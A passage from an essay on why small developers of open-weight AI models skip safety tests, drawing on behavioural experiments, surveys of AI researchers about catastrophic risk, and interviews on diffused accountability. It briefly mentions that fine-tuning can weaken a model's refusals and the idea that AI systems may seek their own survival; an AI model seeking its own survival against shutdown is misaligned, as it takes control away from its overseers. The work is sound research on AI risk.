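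Shared professional duties would be more definite. A profession can agree on a standard of care, the precautions that a competent member takes, and judge its members by it. Robinson and colleagues mention a programmer who was assigned to write software that moved an X-ray machine to various heights above a table. The software worked, but when a technician set the machine to the height of the table top, it crushed a patient. The programmer had completed the task as assigned, but a professional duty would have included asking whether someone might be lying on the table, which the assignment didn't cover.

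The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, already says in its code of ethics that engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and it has passed appropriate tests. A standard for people who adapt open-weight models could be more specific. It might require them to repeat the base model's safety tests after fine-tuning and publish the results, which would take a small developer a few days. Cooper and colleagues recommend rigorous standards of this sort for reusing pre-trained models, with audits at each stage of development, but admit that they are harder to write when many people are involved.

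A standard can matter even to people who never signed it, because it changes what they should have known. This includes hobbyists, who belong to no profession and have no licence to lose. If a standard had told people who fine-tune biology models to repeat the safety tests, the two colleagues who wanted to publish on Friday could not have called the check disproportionate without explaining why their model was an exception. However, Robinson and colleagues count more than 170 sets of guidelines for AI and still find no consensus about who is responsible for what.

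## Experiments on small chances and shared responsibility

Developers who have no good argument for ignoring a small chance of catastrophe may ignore it anyway. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people ignore small chances in this way, though none of the studies below involved AI developers. Many participants were university students, and the decisions studied concerned seat belts, insurance, strangers in trouble, laboratory mice and gifts to charity. Each study tests one step of the reasoning a small developer might follow, usually with little money at stake.

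### Seat belts and insurance

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent deaths and injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suspected that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. The chance of at least one disabling injury over that time is

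1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33%

and the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%. This is the joint-risk formula with trips in place of developers.

The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. They told 41 of them the risks per car trip and the other 38 the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Four people in the per-trip group (10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. In the per-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

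The numbers may not fully explain the difference between the groups, because each group also read advice. The per-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". The study also measured only what people intended to do. Slovic and colleagues were unsure that these intentions would last, because every safe trip without a belt rewards the driver for not wearing one. A developer who releases an untested model and never hears of any harm is similarly rewarded for skipping the tests.

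A lifetime of trips also differs from thousands of developers because all 40,000 trips endanger the same driver, so the total is her own risk. A developer who hears that 10,000 teams have a joint risk of 63% can reply that nearly all of it comes from other people's models. Even a developer who publishes 40 models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, has a total chance of only 0.4%.

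Insurance experiments avoid some of these problems, because people have to pay for protection instead of saying they would use it. In a farm-management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players could insure against five natural hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so each hazard had the same expected loss of $495, and insurance against each cost $500.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
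|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The largest loss would have left a player without the farm. Traditional economic theories of insurance assume that people most want protection from rare losses they could not bear, but only a third of the players bought insurance against this one.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), the original report of the game, discusses two explanations. One is that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold, which is the probability discounting that some philosophers defend. The other is that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so losing $247,500 does not feel 125 times as bad as losing $1,980. If the second explanation is right, a developer might take the small chance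 into account and still neglect safety, because a million deaths do not feel a thousand times worse to them than a thousand.

People also differ widely in how they respond to the same small chance. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. But when the probability was 1%, making the expected loss 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more. The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and found a similar split, which persisted through 50 rounds. If developers are divided in the same way, some will test their models more than the risk justifies and others will not test them at all, even if the average amount of testing looks reasonable.

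Participants in these experiments were told the probabilities, but nobody knows a small developer's chance of causing a catastrophe. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* compared exact and ambiguous probabilities in an insurance experiment with large sums at stake. Many people would pay nothing in either case, but fewer refused when the probability was ambiguous, and those willing to pay would pay more. Uncertainty about the risk might therefore make developers somewhat more careful.

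Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, proposed a more charitable explanation of why some people don't insure. In their theory, these people would weigh the expected loss correctly if they knew the probability, but the time and effort needed to find it out can deter them. This is similar to the earlier argument that the three-person company gains nothing by learning its own risk. However, the theory doesn't explain why many participants in the large-stakes experiment paid nothing even when they were given the exact probability.

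### Emergencies with several witnesses

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York while, according to newspaper reports, 38 neighbours watched and did nothing. Later research has questioned those reports, but they led Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to propose that responsibility had been diffused among the witnesses, so that each felt less obliged to help because others were there too.

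To test the idea, the researchers invited students at New York University to discuss college life over an intercom, each in a separate room. In each discussion, every voice except the participant's was a recording. One recorded student mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. The participant believed that nobody else, one other person or four other people could hear, and had no way to find out what the others were doing. The researchers timed how long the participant took to leave the room and report the seizure.

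Eighty-five percent of participants who thought they alone could hear the seizure reported it before the victim's voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported it, but 38% of those who believed four others were listening never did. The differences are large, but the experiment was small, with only 13 people in each of these two groups.

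The people who stayed in their rooms were worried about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still deciding whether to help. Participants also said the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the comparison between groups shows otherwise. Developers could be just as mistaken about why they skip a test.

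In one variation, five women believed that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. If people leave emergencies to experts, these women should have held back, but all five reported the seizure before the voice cut off. Five people are too few to settle the question, but the result does not support the idea that hobbyists neglect safety because they know that the large laboratories employ specialists.

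Researchers have since repeated the basic finding many times. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed the studies and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In an experiment by Fischer and others, reported in The Psychologist magazine, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those who had company did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

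The three colleagues are probably closer to the people who faced the small man than to those who faced the brute, even though an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a fight. The people who faced the brute could tell at once that somebody was in danger, but the colleagues will see no victim when they publish their protocol assistant on Friday.

A seizure victim doesn't need every listener to help, so Darley and Latané used the joint-risk formula to calculate the chance that at least one would respond. The table applies the formula to the reports made before the voice cut off, and also gives the chance that every listener would respond. Both calculations treat the listeners' decisions as independent.

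| Listeners | Chance that a given listener reports | Chance that at least one reports | Chance that all report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% | 38% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% | 0.3% |

By this point the victim was about equally safe with one, two or five listeners, because having more possible helpers made up for each one's greater reluctance. (The larger group was slower to help. After 45 seconds, a single listener had about a 50% chance of having responded, and the group of five had none.) But if the victim had needed all five to act, help would have come only 0.3% of the time, compared with 44% if each had been as willing as someone who felt alone.

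In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues found the same contrast between individuals and groups outside the laboratory. Somebody intervened in most of the public conflicts they studied, but most bystanders did nothing. They used security-camera recordings of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

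These conflicts took place in city centres with many bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The researchers counted even an open-hand gesture towards an aggressor as help, but the recordings had no sound, so they missed anyone who helped only by speaking. Because they did not compare people in groups with people who were alone, their results do not contradict the bystander effect. They also cite a reanalysis of older experiments, which found that when bystanders were separated but knew about one another, as is usually the case for developers, larger groups were more likely to provide help.

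If a popular base model has a visible flaw, a large community of developers is reassuring, because one person who reports it can warn everybody. As with the volunteer's dilemma, problems arise when one contribution is not enough. Nobody outside the three-person company can test the protocol assistant before Friday, or even knows that it needs testing. The three colleagues are the only witnesses, so they are mistaken if they feel that the wider community shares their duty.

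### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied a situation in which one selfish person was enough to cause harm, whereas in the seizure experiment one helpful person was enough to prevent it. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, and showed them all a video of mice being gassed. Of these, 124 then decided alone whether to accept €10 to have the researchers arrange for a healthy young mouse to be gassed. The mouse would otherwise live for about two years. Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money.

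The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group would do. Each group had eight mice, and all eight would die if even one member took the money. Anyone who took it received €10 whatever the others chose. This time 58.6% did so, and every mouse in all sixteen groups died. (Laboratories had bred the mice but could not use them and would have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

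A choice is pivotal if it changes the outcome. In a group, refusing the money was pivotal only if the other seven refused too. Let b be the probability that a participant gives to this, and let c be the value that the participant puts on saving eight mice, in units of €10. Refusing is then worth b × c on average and costs one unit, so someone who follows this rule takes the money if

b × c ≤ 1

A person who would give up €40 to save the mice has a c of 4, and will take the €10 if they think there is at most a 25% chance that all the others will refuse. The mice then die even though this person multiplied the small chance by what is at stake, as Parfit recommended for voters, rather than ignoring it.

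The participants' choices broadly fitted the rule, since those who thought a refusal more likely to matter took the money less often. From these choices, Falk and colleagues estimated that participants valued eight mice at about €71 on average. That estimate depends on their model, but if it is roughly right, the groups killed animals that their members valued at much more than the €10 each member could earn. About 18% of the participants who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused.

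The researchers repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could keep €10 or have €15 donated. In groups of eight, a single selfish choice cancelled a joint donation of €120. Some groups chose at the same time, while in others people chose one after another and could see how many earlier members had been selfish. The researchers then gave most participants an unannounced second round.

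| | Selfish choices, first round | Selfish choices, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% | almost the same |
| Groups choosing simultaneously | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Groups choosing in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in those groups | 43.3% | 76.7% |

None of the groups that chose simultaneously made its donation, and only two of the 30 that chose in turn did. Once somebody had been selfish, about 95% of those who chose later in that round were selfish too. Those who went first were initially hardly more selfish than people who decided alone. Falk and colleagues suggest that some hoped to set an example, while others did not want to be the one who destroyed the donation. Most of this restraint disappeared after a round in which it had achieved nothing.

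Repeating a decision can make people more selfish even without a group's influence. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result of an earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech, which had seemed to show that markets erode moral values, but traced the erosion to repeated play. This criticism applies much less to the charity experiment, because the behavior of people who decided alone hardly changed between the two rounds.

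Participants might have told themselves that they were powerless because it was convenient. To check, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the chance that the other seven members of a group would all be generous, and their answers were about as high as the participants' own. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance, which was about 0.2% in the first round. Participants therefore overestimated their own influence, and by the rule above, better information would have made them more selfish. This counts against trying to make developers careful by telling them how many others are doing the same work.

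The experiment tests the replaceability argument, not the small-chance argument. The mice were certain to die if anyone took the money, so one participant's restraint had only a small chance of saving them. Twenty teams that could each publish the same dangerous model are in much the same position. But if the protocol assistant poses a danger of its own, the experiment gives no reason to expect the three colleagues to skip their check.

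### Does a moral norm stop people using the excuse?

If everyone around them agreed that an act was wrong, people might reject the excuse that someone else would have done it. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) investigated this in a series of experiments. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use the excuse to justify a selfish act when a social norm condemned the act, but were more inclined to use it when there was no such norm. The published version is more cautious, concluding only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

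Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that people could stop obeying a norm they still held. Their participants traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade a single unit, so someone who held back could reduce the harm. In another, each trader could supply the whole market, so others could easily replace anyone who held back. In the single-unit market, 16% of participants attempted trades that earned a tiny profit and did comparatively great harm, compared with 83% in the market where everyone was replaceable. Participants judged trading to be about equally inappropriate in both.

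Most people took part, so a few callous traders could not have produced this result. Ziegler and colleagues also ran the market with only people whose moral preferences were close to the middle, and it did just as much harm. They also showed participants selected information from earlier sessions, and those who came to believe that more people were trading traded more themselves. This is better evidence of causation than the mouse experiment, because the researchers changed participants' beliefs instead of only asking about them. It supports the view that people do harm because they think they are replaceable, at least in a laboratory market.

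Hearing the excuse may be enough to make people choose more selfishly. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,414 people in Germany to choose between pairs of products, such as a flight from Munich to Paris and a train ticket that cost €25 more but caused 156 kg less carbon dioxide. The choices were hypothetical, but for a random fifth of participants the researchers paid out one choice, as cash or as a donation to a group that reduces emissions. Some participants read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, statements like this led to more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothes, even though the product facts were the same. People who read them also thought selfish choices were more common and more acceptable.

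If that result holds up, the excuse can weaken the norm that is supposed to keep people from using it. Developers may not have much of a norm to begin with. People generally disapprove of cancelling children's vaccines, but there is no similar disapproval of publishing a fine-tuned model without repeating the base model's safety tests. Even on Bartling and Özdemir's more hopeful account, small developers seem to be in the situation where people accept the excuse.

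### From the laboratory to a release decision

The students who heard a seizure had six minutes to act, while the three colleagues have days and could easily take weeks. The extra time should remove some of the confusion that Darley and Latané observed, because a developer can ask a colleague, read about suitable tests, or write to the maker of the base model. But time alone may not end the indecision, since none of the students who had failed to report the seizure within three minutes reported it later. Practice did not help much in the other experiments either. People were as divided after fifty rounds of insurance as before, and the charity groups became more selfish in a second round.

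Expertise probably makes a larger difference. A person who trains models can find out more easily than most people whether one of them gives dangerous help, and if Kunreuther and Pauly are right, easier access to information should lead to more precautions. An expert should also find it harder to believe that nobody could have known. But an expert may also know that twenty other teams have the same model, and in the market experiment, people who thought they were replaceable did the most harm.

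The participants had almost no reputation to lose. Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes, so even the person handing over the money didn't know what they had chosen. A company that publishes under its own name has customers and future employers to think about, so it has reason to be more careful than these students were. That reason is weaker when outsiders cannot see the neglect. Few readers of a model card will notice that it leaves out a test, and a developer who uploads models under a false name is as anonymous as the participants were. Reputation may also deter the first dangerous release more than later ones, if developers are like the people in the charity experiment, who disliked being the first to destroy the donation but readily followed someone else.

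Some differences suggest that developers would take less care than the participants did. Two weeks of work costs a small company far more than €10. The mice were certain to die, and participants had seen how, whereas a developer is asked to prevent an epidemic that will almost certainly never happen. Also, the people in the seat-belt and insurance studies were protecting themselves. If many people will not pay to protect their own farms from a rare disaster, they would probably not be much keener to pay to protect strangers.

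None of these experiments changed people's beliefs about their own small chance of causing great harm to others while keeping the cost of prevention the same. A researcher could test the small-chance argument directly by giving developers a model to prepare for release and telling some of them that such models are more dangerous than they had thought. The researcher would then offer everyone the same safety test at the same price and count how many in each group ran it.

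## Surveys of AI researchers

Developers need small-chance reasoning only if they believe that someone's AI could cause a catastrophe. Surveys are fairly good evidence that many AI researchers believe this. They are weaker evidence of what small developers believe, because most respondents were academics and professionals with published papers or advanced degrees, and many people who post models on Hugging Face have neither.

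### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and co-authors sent a survey to 2,652 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, reports that the median respondent gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20%. The article also summarises a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, in which 36% of the 327 respondents found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Those respondents were about 5% of the people the survey was aimed at.

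The article's own results come mainly from an October 2023 survey. The research group AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. There were 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The group offered each person $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid hearing mainly from people already worried about AI.

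All respondents estimated how likely various long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" were, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also got one of three questions about human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The table combines figures from the journal article and the January 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues.

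| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Extremely bad effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

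The wording seems to have affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row should be no higher than in the first. But the second row's median was twice as high, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to imagine. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. That is a fair criticism of most of them, but the one question that named a cause produced the highest estimates.

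Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. His objection applies to the last row of the table, but the extinction questions did not state that assumption, and their medians were no lower than that row's.

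If many people declined for reasons like Dietterich's, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have called an extremely bad outcome impossible, the share of people giving it at least a 5% chance would only fall from 58% to about 49%.

We know less about the much larger number who never opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people would too, although Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. A better reason to trust the result is that people already campaigning about AI risk cannot account for the median, since respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of such machines also gave extinction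 a median chance of 5%.

A more serious doubt is whether the 5% figure reflects what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Still, the survey is better evidence that researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously than that they think it has a 1 in 20 chance.

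AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Its *FAQ* says the results are "coming soon", and the journal article covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

### What worries researchers most

A survey from University College London seems to contradict these findings. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe it as probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with more than 4,000 respondents. The respondents worked in industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, a member of the team. Asked in an open question what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

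The question does not support that headline, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. AI Impacts found the same order of concern when it asked 1,345 people about eleven dangers over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. They could rate both as serious, whereas the London researchers asked for only one worry.

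AI Impacts criticises the London survey for its 4% response rate, its unclear choice of whom to invite, and its apparent exclusion of 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own rival survey, but the low response rate is a real weakness. The answers are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the London team collected them in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived.

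Even so, the London result matters for small developers. People who rate a danger as serious when a questionnaire mentions it may rarely think of it otherwise. A developer preparing a release gets no such prompt, and may never consider whether the chance of catastrophe is small enough to ignore.

### Estimates from risk specialists

The most recent of these surveys used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than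 a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

If companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable measures, both estimates fell to 12%. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic without further measures. By the joint-risk formula, eighteen independent 10% chances give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this, because they did not ask about joint risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

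These numbers are higher than the AI Impacts medians partly because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than human extinction. The choice of experts probably matters too. The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents came through professional networks and a public form where people could volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

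### Support for safety work

In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people AI Impacts asked thought that society should give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The question defined such research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. Most of the researchers whom Zhang and co-authors surveyed in 2019 also wanted more priority for safety, and thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. Such a review would apply to the respondents' own work as well as other people's, though they may have expected someone else to carry it out.

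Researchers were less sure that safety was urgent. In 2023, AI Impacts described to researchers a concern raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. They may have changed their minds after three more years of rapid progress.

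Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. With a few recruited in other ways, the sample came to 111. Among the statements they rated were these:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
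| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, because 77% and 43% add up to 120%. A person can consistently think that a risk deserves professional attention and that the public exaggerates it. The low figure in the last row is evidence against the theory that researchers skip safety work because they see it as a waste of time. Respondents from industry disagreed with that statement even more strongly than academics did, although only about 18 people in the sample worked in industry.

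Many respondents knew little about the theory of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Of the sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

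Field suggests that some scepticism about safety comes from not knowing the research, but the evidence is weak. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation probably comes from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know these terms because the subject worries them.

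Field also tested the explanation more directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. The test was limited, since the texts took only a few minutes to read and only 87 people got past this point in the survey. But the result does not support the hope that explaining the danger to developers would be enough to make them take more care.

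A small developer needs other knowledge more than an understanding of instrumental convergence. The three colleagues with the Korean protocol assistant, for example, could know that further training can weaken a model's refusals without knowing about instrumental convergence.

### Whose job researchers think safety is

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the same ratings on most of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, though the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that they could not "overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors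 are".

A small developer could cite these ratings to argue that safety is someone else's job. Saeri and colleagues think that measures by deployers and users would come too late or be too small in scale to address the gravest harms. A developer of general-purpose AI can reduce several risks at once by making one model safer.

This argument is weaker for open-weight models. Saeri and colleagues expect general-purpose developers to secure a model's weights, filter its inputs and check its outputs, but a developer gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights.

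The three colleagues also don't clearly belong among the less responsible groups. The experts rated developers of specialised AI separately from developers of general-purpose AI, and a team that turns a language model into a biology assistant would probably count as a specialised developer. One expert called both kinds of developer primarily responsible, because both make decisions about a model's design. The categories depend on what an organisation does, not on its size, so we cannot tell whether the experts would have excused a company of three.

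The scale limits what the ratings can show. Its definition of responsibility combined how much an actor ought to lead, how able it was to act and how much it contributed to the harm. A small developer might therefore get a low score for lacking staff, even from an expert who thought it had a clear duty to test its own model. The experts also rated each actor separately, so giving the large laboratories a 5 did not require giving any other actor a lower score.

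Saeri and colleagues recommend that general-purpose developers and governance actors keep the main responsibility while others add layers of protection. They warn that responsibility shared among many actors could become an "accountability sink", in which nobody takes responsibility.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 published AI researchers. Of those who saw the statement that AI developers should start putting safeguards in place now, 68% agreed. On whether governments should regulate immediately, 41% were in favour and 40% against. However, the survey was about AI that might have feelings, and the statement about safeguards did not specify the risks or who faced them. The result suggests that researchers see safety as partly the developer's job, but it does not show that they were thinking of fine-tuned models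 on Hugging Face.

### Why concern does not lead to more safety work

Most researchers want more safety research, but few specialise in it. In 2023 about 10% of the AI Impacts respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share in the community working on existential risk from AI. If so, around 60% of respondents wanted society to do more safety research but were not part of that community.

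The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the survey's definition of safety research was broad. It included, for example, work on making models easier to interpret, which a researcher can do without any particular interest in extinction risk.

Researchers can also want society to do more safety research without being inconsistent if they don't do it themselves, just as people can want more nurses without becoming nurses. A specialist in computer vision may reasonably think that others would be better at it. This defence applies to research, which one person can do for everybody, but not to the precautions that each team has to take with its own model.

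The small-chance argument offers another explanation. Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, and that the danger is spread evenly and independently over 20,000 researchers, roughly the number AI Impacts tried to contact. Each researcher's own chance of causing extinction is then about 1 in 400,000. The researcher can correctly say in a survey that the field is dangerous and also correctly say that their own work is almost certainly harmless. But with eight billion people alive, a 1 in 400,000 chance of extinction amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. The even split is unrealistic, but it shows how a researcher can worry about the field and still be indifferent to their own share of the risk.

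The AI Impacts questions and the London team's open question concerned AI as a whole. Field's respondents rated statements about AI and AI researchers in general, and the Delphi experts rated whole categories of developer. None of these surveys asked people how likely their own next model was to contribute to a catastrophe, so they cannot show whether researchers exempt their own work from the danger they see in the field.

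It would help if surveys also asked a representative sample of developers how likely their own next model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and what the average chance is across all developers' next models. Any one developer could be right to give a below-average figure for its own model, but a representative sample could not all be right to do so. If developers' estimates for their own models averaged a tenth of their estimates for all models, they would as a group be underestimating their own risk or overestimating other developers'.

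Another explanation, which doesn't require researchers to think about their own share of the risk, is that many expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its dangers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% chose faster than the current speed and 35% chose slower. These beliefs could explain why someone continues to build AI despite the risk, but not why they would skip an easy precaution such as testing, because a tested model brings the same benefits.

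Some researchers may also not believe their own probability estimates firmly enough to act on them. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. That is odd, because the group's median estimate of the chance of extinction is at least 5%. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. If he is right, many of them gave a probability only because the survey asked for one. They had no settled belief in the danger, so they could neglect it without first reasoning that their own chance of causing it was small.

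## Interviews with developers and statements in their papers

The surveys asked researchers about AI in general. Other researchers have interviewed developers about the systems they were building and studied what authors write about the possible harms of their own papers. Many of these developers and authors could name a harm, and many then explained why somebody else should prevent it.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, most for about an hour. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI systems can do harm, but nearly always thought that people outside their own team should deal with it.

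### How dividing up software divides responsibility

Since the 1970s, programmers have built large systems out of self-contained parts called modules. Someone who uses a module needs to know what it does but not how it works, and someone who writes one doesn't need to know much about the rest of the system. This lets many people work at once and a small team build on software it could not have written itself. Widder and Nafus argue that working this way also trains developers to treat the people their software affects as one more thing outside the module.

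Participants pictured AI development as a supply chain. Researchers at the top invent general methods, engineers in the middle turn these into trained models and demonstrations, and companies at the bottom build products for particular customers. An academic near the top, who had found a new way to optimise machine-learning models, said the method's uses were potentially endless. Nothing about it concerned him beyond the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Another participant compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then uses it to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

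An engineer had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from open-source parts and published it for others to build on. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because he had not written it. He also did not think it was his job to look for biased translations, since he expected any engineer who used his work to know about bias. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. The three colleagues with the Korean protocol assistant are in much the same position, between the developers of the base model and the students who use the assistant.

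Distance from the user does not fully explain why developers feel little responsibility, because leaving questions about use to a colleague can have much the same effect as leaving them to another company. One participant at the bottom of the chain was the technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients. He worried about flaws that would make the company look bad and approved of vetting customers, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

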